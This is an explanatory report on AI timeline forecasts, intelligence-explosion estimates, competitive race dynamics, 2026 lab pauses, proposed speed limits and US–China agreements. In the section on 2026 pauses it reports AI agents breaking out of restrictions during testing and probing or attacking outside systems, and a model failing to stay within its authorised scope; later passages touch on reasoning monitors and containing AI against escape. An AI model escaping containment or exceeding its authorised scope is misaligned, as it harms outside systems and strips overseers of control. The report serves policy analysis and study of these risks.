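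In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much more demanding event: when would most of the panel agree that artificial general intelligence exists? The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting competitions. Artificial general intelligence here meant a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

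The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume the event happens before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40 percent chance that it happens by 2050.

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, people who had published at leading AI venues, and released the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but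 they are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts does not know why.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | A leading model can train its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms strong professionals in all desk work | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
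| AI Impacts, researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |

Clark and the panel could both be right, because AI research is one occupation among hundreds, and it is the one AI companies are working hardest to automate.

The AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, when AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Only about 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), however, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

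### Twenty-five researchers explain their views

Interviews can show why researchers disagree, but not how many hold each view. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The paper describes an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

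Only two of the 25 researchers interviewed clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 of the interviews, researchers doubted that growth would be explosive, because of technical limits such as computing power and data. These answers are compatible, because people can worry a great deal about something they consider unlikely.

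Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work and a company scientist who expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

Each side had an explanation for the other's views. A company researcher said that colleagues had seen earlier objections to AI progress proven false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI, and some participants noted that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which widens the gap. The academic profession rewards criticism, and one academic said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

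The sample overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they found through searches for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", conference workshops (including one on self-improving models), and personal recommendations.

### The chance of acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast. The organizations defined this as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median probability was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

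Both groups also gave estimates assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median was almost unchanged at 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' rose to 18 percent. The specialists thought acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

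These low numbers are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they appear. The forecasters did not expect computing power to grow much faster, so almost all the acceleration would have to come from algorithms and later training. At the growth rates used earlier, algorithms would have to improve by nearly six years' worth every year. The two-year period would also have to begin by January 2027, so someone who expected automation in 2028 and a rapid acceleration afterwards would have answered "no".

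Estimates without a deadline are closer to 50 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds that a feedback loop would accelerate progress at roughly 50 percent, and Davidson and Houlden put them at about 60 percent. In Tadepalli's simulations, acceleration sustains itself 49 percent of the time. All of these estimates depend heavily on how quickly AI software has been improving, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In Tadepalli's model, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. A probability near 50 percent may therefore mostly reflect poor measurement of that rate.

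The estimates also concern whether progress would keep accelerating, though it could do so too slowly to count as an explosion. Toby Ord argues that each generation of AI takes a minimum time to build. This is a reason to expect acceleration to level off, but his argument does not include a probability.

Polls of researchers may not be very informative unless the question is precise. The publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 26 percent said that self-improving AI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The definition required only that a system help create a better version of itself, which could then continue the process with little human involvement.

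### No forecast of the century itself

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* includes a question about tenfold faster technological progress, which is the closest thing to a forecast of a century of progress in a decade. But the question also covers the acceleration of AI itself, so the answers can't give a separate probability for a century of progress in a decade.

Economic forecasts are a poor substitute for direct forecasts of an intelligence explosion. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment blog post, describes a survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Only the AI specialists expected economic growth above 4 percent a year, even if AI advanced rapidly by 2030. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Both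 are far below the 13 percent productivity growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition requires. However, the decade in their definition would begin only after AI had matched the world's researchers, which might be well after 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 percent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 percent that its impact would compare with the rise of humans. These forecasts are about the size of AI's effects rather than the pace of invention. A technology can transform the world without invention speeding up, as electricity did over a century.

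### Why multiplying the probabilities can mislead

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI research is fully automated by some date, a 50 percent chance that progress then accelerates, and a 50 percent chance that a century of progress follows. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of all three. The first figure happens to match Clark's and the second is close to the model-based estimates, but the third is invented.

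The 15 percent is the probability of only one route to a century of progress in a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, that much progress happens without any feedback loop. Automation might also come after the chosen date. The table adds both possibilities, again with invented numbers.

| Route to a century in a decade | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Automation by the date, then acceleration | 60% × 50% × 50% | 15% |
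| Automation by the date, without acceleration | 60% × 50% × 25% | 7.5% |
| No full automation by the date | 40% × 25% | 10% |
| Total | | 32.5% |

The total is more than twice the original figure, although none of the original three probabilities has changed.

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the second and third probabilities are not conditional on the earlier steps. If AI automates research by 2028, it will probably have turned out to be better at research than most people expected, which makes acceleration more likely. Forecasts of dates usually allow for a possible slowdown by governments or companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim assumes there is none, so its probability should be higher than one calculated from such forecasts.

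### How earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament had thought AI very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Todd found similar errors in forecasts made since then, including his own.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
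|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. A year later, the median expert consulted by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to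 validate the result. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models generalise poorly beyond their training data, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus could still be right about work that is harder to check than a proof.

AI Impacts' date for machines that can do every task has also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Good forecasters should revise their dates in both directions, so repeated revisions toward earlier dates suggest that the previous dates were too late. But there have been only three revisions, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new.

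Some predictions were too early. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's prediction that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Amodei's prediction still has time to come true. Todd finds that company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and that events they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. His review covers 18 months of unusually fast progress, so it may make their predictions look more accurate than they usually are.

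Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and total employment by now. Their mistakes have mainly been about test scores and revenue. Those mistakes are a reason to expect automated AI research sooner than survey respondents predict, but they are much weaker evidence about whether other technologies would advance faster.

Outside forecasters may soon have less evidence. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. If companies do keep these models to themselves, their staff would be best placed to forecast an intelligence explosion, but they also have the most money at stake.

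## Why is continued scaling the default, and what has been done to slow it?

Scaling continues by default because a developer that slows down alone falls behind, and no government limits how fast AI may advance. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their work for safety reasons, but they acted separately, often for only a few weeks, and kept releasing stronger models. By the end of November their leaders were calling for common limits, but the industry had not agreed on any.

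### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or to slow down. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a developer under two sets of assumptions. The first set makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. The second makes it a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

| Outcome for a developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
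|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival slows | 4 | 3 |
| Both slow | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It slows while its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing. Trust does not help, because a developer that is certain its rival will slow still gains by racing. A fine of more than 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice for each developer.

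In the stag hunt, a developer wants to do whatever its rival does. If it thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to slow, slowing is worth 2.8 on average and racing is worth 2.6. Below 50 percent, racing is better. Two developers who both prefer a slowdown can still end up racing because neither trusts the other, but a believable promise to slow could be enough to stop them.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. Whether developers are in that situation depends on how dangerous they think racing is, how far apart they are in the race, and whether they can check on each other.

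### What decides which game it is

Fear of a disaster can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a disaster would hurt both developers equally, is equally likely whether one or both race, and carries an expected loss of 2 for each. The payoff for racing alone then falls from 4 to 2. Each developer gets 0 if both race, and a developer that slows alone gets −1. If both slow, each still gets 3, which is now the best outcome for both. Any expected loss above 1 has this effect.

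Some leading researchers believe the danger is at least that large. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Hinton called a 10 percent risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". But developers will hold back only if they share this belief. A developer that thinks the danger is small will race whatever its rival does, and a worried rival then loses less by racing too.

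Other harms, such as lawsuits, stolen models and lost customers, fall mainly on the company that causes them. If a company expects these harms to outweigh the benefits of racing, it will slow down even if its rivals do not. This may explain why companies sometimes paused work on their own in 2026.

Caution can also bring rewards. Anthropic tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "race to the top". It gives a company more reason to slow down on its own, but he concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

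The size of a company's lead determines how long it can slow down alone before a rival catches up. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A company with a three-month lead would lose it in six months if it worked at half its rival's speed. A company that is behind might also reject a common slowdown, because it could be left in second place.

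Whether rivals can see each other's work matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two developers collect their payoffs every month for a year, and each slows until it catches the other racing. Compared with keeping its word, a developer that secretly races from the first day gains 1 a month until its rival notices and loses 1 a month once both are racing. It ends the year 10 worse off if the rival notices after one month, but 4 better off if the rival takes eight. A fixed end date also weakens an agreement in its last months, when a cheater has little left to lose.

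Financial incentives make racing more attractive in either game. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But investors do not always punish caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which began trading in November, were up about 8 percent on the morning it announced new delays. This is weak evidence, since it covers one morning's trading in a newly listed company.

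### What the companies paused in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Until February 2026, it committed the company to pausing development if those safeguards were inadequate, even if it had to pause alone. Anthropic then removed this commitment. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is consistent with competitive incentives, since a company without a lead loses the most by stopping.

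OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some work between July and September, after AI agents broke out of their restrictions during tests or training and attacked or probed outside systems. OpenAI described its first pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported a broader OpenAI pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

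| Announced | Company | What it stopped | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run until August 28 | The release of GPT-6 Astra, which began on September 3 |
| August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
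| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models |
| September | OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Development of later models once the broader pause ended |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Safety work, and research with its existing models |

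OpenAI said it would end the broader September pause only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Cancelling a release does not necessarily slow AI research, because the company can still use the model internally. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed slowing the frontier in September, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion runs inside the companies, so if they did this, it could continue while outsiders saw less of it. Anthropic's decision to delay the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which The Straits Times also reports, affects the loop more directly.

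Delaying a training run also has a limited effect. If the best ECI score keeps rising by 14 points a year, a six-week delay sets progress back by about 1.6 points, a little more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The actual setback may be smaller, because researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to safety and security, and is moving over 100 more, which could slow progress for longer than the six-week delay.

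Amodei says no incident prompted the November delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January. But the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google has released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October.

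METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This suggests a larger effect than the public evidence showed in early October, although it covers only one company. The speedup also puts a company that slows alone at a greater disadvantage, since a rival that kept using its best AI for research would pull ahead faster.

### What the industry has asked for

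In late July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that competitive pressure prevents any one company from slowing by itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company helped with the wording.

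The letter's signatories ask only for a way to slow down later, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is easy to mistake for a call to slow down now, but someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely could still sign it as a precaution.

Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI's capabilities, so that safety work can keep up, but that they should not halt training. He proposes three steps:

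1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Any later agreement would depend on detecting cheating, which the first step makes easier. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see the most valuable research may be unable to tell how quickly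 a company is advancing.

The second step is harder for the companies to take alone. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. The third step involves the rivalry between the United States and China, whose governments have so far agreed only to talk and share information about incidents.

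His November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block a release or further internal training. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also limit speed by requiring a waiting period before a much better model can help build the next one, and by setting capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

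Chan and colleagues offer similar options without endorsing one design. Governments could require companies to report how far they have automated AI research and how fast their algorithms are improving. They could allow development to continue only with safeguards such as close monitoring of automated research, or limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. Chan and colleagues cite the inspectors whom American regulators assign to nuclear plants and the officials who examine banks as examples of supervision inside companies.

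Reporting would not slow anyone directly, but it could show whether an intelligence explosion was beginning. It would also give rivals some evidence of each other's pace, which could make a promise to slow down more believable.

### A wait between generations

Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for all developers, which a qualified agency could extend.

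A waiting period sets a minimum for how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time, so its effect depends on how fast the loop already is. The table is based on the least favourable case for a developer, in which each generation of AI is essential for building the next and no progress happens during the wait.

| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Pace if a generation otherwise takes 90 days | Pace if a generation otherwise takes 10 days |
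|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 100% | 100% |
| 14 days | 26 | 87% | 42% |
| 60 days | 6 | 60% | 14% |
| 90 days | 4 | 50% | 10% |

A 14-day wait would barely slow AI progress at today's pace, but it would slow progress much more if AI began to produce a better successor every few days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The actual slowdown would be smaller than the table shows, because people and older models would keep working during the wait, and each generation could improve more than the last.

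The rule also depends on what counts as a new frontier model. A company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step required a wait. Better software around an existing model might not count as a new model. Evaluators would have to compare each model with the one that last went through a waiting period, so that small improvements could not add up unnoticed.

### Limiting how far capabilities can rise

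To limit capability gains, companies and regulators would first have to choose a measure of capability. They might, for example, allow the best ECI score to rise by at most five points every six months. A company would use smaller training runs to forecast its next model's score, and would reduce the planned run if the forecast exceeded the limit. Evaluators would test the model at intervals during training, and the company would stop training when the model reached the limit.

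Ordinary tests are badly suited to this because the best models are already near the limit of what several of them, including METR's, can measure. A company can also make a model do better or worse on a particular test without changing its general ability by the same amount.

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed instead using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki published the scores of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of company code that OpenAI had kept out of training.

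The next table lists the scores he links to new abilities. The middle column converts each score into the probability a model typically gave the right token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
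| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which prediction score. He suggests that developers agree not to go past a certain score until they have reached a safety milestone. His example is a replacement for the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. He expects that AI could help produce many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for work on monitoring to keep up.

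Companies would have to measure perplexity in the same way, because they divide text into tokens differently. If OpenAI's model scores 0.76 on code that it splits into 100 tokens, another model that predicts the code equally well but splits it into 130 tokens would score 0.58. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make its models look closer to the limit, as Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but finding test material that no company has trained on would be harder.

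A larger weakness is that perplexity measures only pretraining. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed score and then make the model more capable through reinforcement learning or better tools. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much this matters using open models, which anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores for open models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

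If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow progress from 14 points a year to about seven. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of training the limit did not cover. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to these companies.

A limit on training compute would leave a similar gap. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled every year, it would add about seven ECI points a year even with no growth in compute. Automated research could widen this gap by finding better algorithms faster. A perplexity limit would cover pretraining improvements from both algorithms and chips. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure.

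A slowdown could be tied to a time limit or a safety milestone. With a time limit, AI advances at a known rate even if safety research makes no progress. With a milestone, AI could stop advancing for years if the milestone is hard to reach, or hardly slow at all if it is easy. Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would check it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

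### Objections to slowing

Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. He also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If the first country to build much stronger AI gains a lasting advantage, slowing first could be a disastrous mistake, and the race is close to a prisoner's dilemma. But if neither country could control the AI it built, winning would be worth much less.

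Amodei shares part of this concern. He thinks a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to protect its companies' models from theft, so that American companies have room to slow down a little.

How much American companies can slow down without falling behind depends on the size of their lead. Under the assumptions of the waiting-period table, a 60-day wait would slow them by up to 40 percent. At 40 percent, they would lose nearly five months of their lead each year if Chinese companies did not slow down, so a six-month lead would last about 15 months and a 12-month lead about two and a half years. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is effectively larger, because he doubts that Chinese companies would advance much beyond the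 frontier once they reached it. If Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models, they would also slow down when American companies did.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has suggested that the whole industry does not need to slow down, noting that Meta delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This approach works for dangers that would hurt Meta more than a delay would. It works less well for dangers that would mostly hurt other people, because Meta would bear the full burden of a delay and get only part of the benefit.

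Some critics worry more about whoever enforces the limits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. He also fears that the largest companies would write rules that keep out smaller ones. Applying the rules only near the frontier would spare most small companies, but not one that was about to catch up. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could use a badly designed law to slow every company except one it favoured.

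Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's rules might be too easy to evade. Companies already test their models and write risk reports, and a company that wanted to mislead a regulator could meet the law's requirements with a report that revealed little. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy for its own decisions.

### What the rules already require

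On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

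The accord does not limit how fast the companies may advance. In game terms, it makes each player's choices easier to see without changing the payoffs. An outside auditor could still make a future limit easier to enforce, and Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Existing laws on frontier AI mainly require companies to disclose information. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Chan and colleagues examined both laws and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They found that each either does not adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or does not specify what companies must report about it. A company could therefore automate its research completely without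 telling a regulator how fast it was progressing.

Export controls have come closest to limiting the pace of AI development. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with them, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of the Anthropic models. These interventions show that the American government can act quickly when officials are worried about a particular model. But they only restricted access to finished models and did not limit how fast the companies could train new ones.

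Congress could go further, but legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a law that addresses public concerns about AI, as Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Trump could veto it, so unless he changes his mind, a federal speed limit would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers until his term ends in January 2029.

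## What could rival states agree to, and could they check it?

An American law limiting the pace of AI development would not bind Chinese companies, so a lasting slowdown would probably require an agreement between the two governments. Within a few years they could probably check a limit on large training runs, because such runs need huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. A limit on new algorithms would be much harder to check, because people can share an algorithm in an email. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither had agreed to slow its AI development.

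### A ceiling that rises in step

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040*, known as Plan A, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It is a year-by-year scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to either. The governments order the factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check that they comply.

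The countries then look for existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the countries can trace many of the others through sales records. AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 percent of all existing chips. The owners move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor how the other uses its chips.

Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but only up to a capability ceiling. From the early 2030s, the two governments raise the ceiling together, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. The ceiling also applies to software. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies must publish new algorithms, and an international body called the Consortium decides which are too dangerous to use.

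In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling when AI reaches about the level of the most brilliant people. These systems then work on making more powerful AI safe, inside data centres designed to stop them escaping. Around 2040, if people have become very confident in the systems, governments give them final control over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. People build superintelligence only after this handover.

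Alexander gives three reasons against going more slowly. The deal could fall apart, hidden chips could eventually produce a dangerous system, and better technology could let people train such a system on ordinary laboratory equipment.

In the scenario, China agrees because it shares some of America's fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The scenario's explanation for why the United States gives up its lead is weaker, because it simply assumes that American leaders make good decisions.

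### A halt without an end date

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, proposes a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous AI advances while letting people keep using today's beneficial applications.

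One draft agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of the computing used for Grok 4. It would also require owners to keep any chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. The largest cluster allowed outside these facilities, running at typical efficiency, would take about five years to reach the training limit.

A limit on computing would not be enough if algorithms kept improving. If their efficiency tripled each year, then in less than six years a training run just under the limit could produce a model that matches Grok 4. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

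| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues under a rising ceiling | Stops above 10^24 operations |
| Research on algorithms | Allowed, but companies must publish it and cannot use dangerous techniques | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence |
| Chips | Production grows under joint control | Owners bring them together for inspection |
| Length | Until about 2040 | No fixed end, possibly decades |
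| What ends the restriction | Confidence that AI systems at the ceiling are safe enough to guide the next step | Confidence that development can continue without the danger |

The two agreements also differ in how much a cheater could gain. Under Plan A, a secret project has to catch up with legal AI that improves until the mid-2030s and then stays at about the level of the most brilliant people. Under MIRI's draft, legal AI stops improving, so even a modest secret project could eventually have the world's strongest AI. But Plan A greatly increases the number of chips that a government could seize if it abandoned the deal.

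### Deterrence, or preparing without a deal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states might restrain each other without an agreement. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each country would know this in advance, so none would expect to win by racing. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

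The main objection to deterrence is that nobody would know when to attack. A nuclear strike is obvious, but a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen on chips that had been running for years. A government that waited for clear evidence might act too late, but attacking earlier might start a war over an ordinary training run. Deterrence would therefore work better if the two sides could inspect each other's data centres, which would require an agreement.

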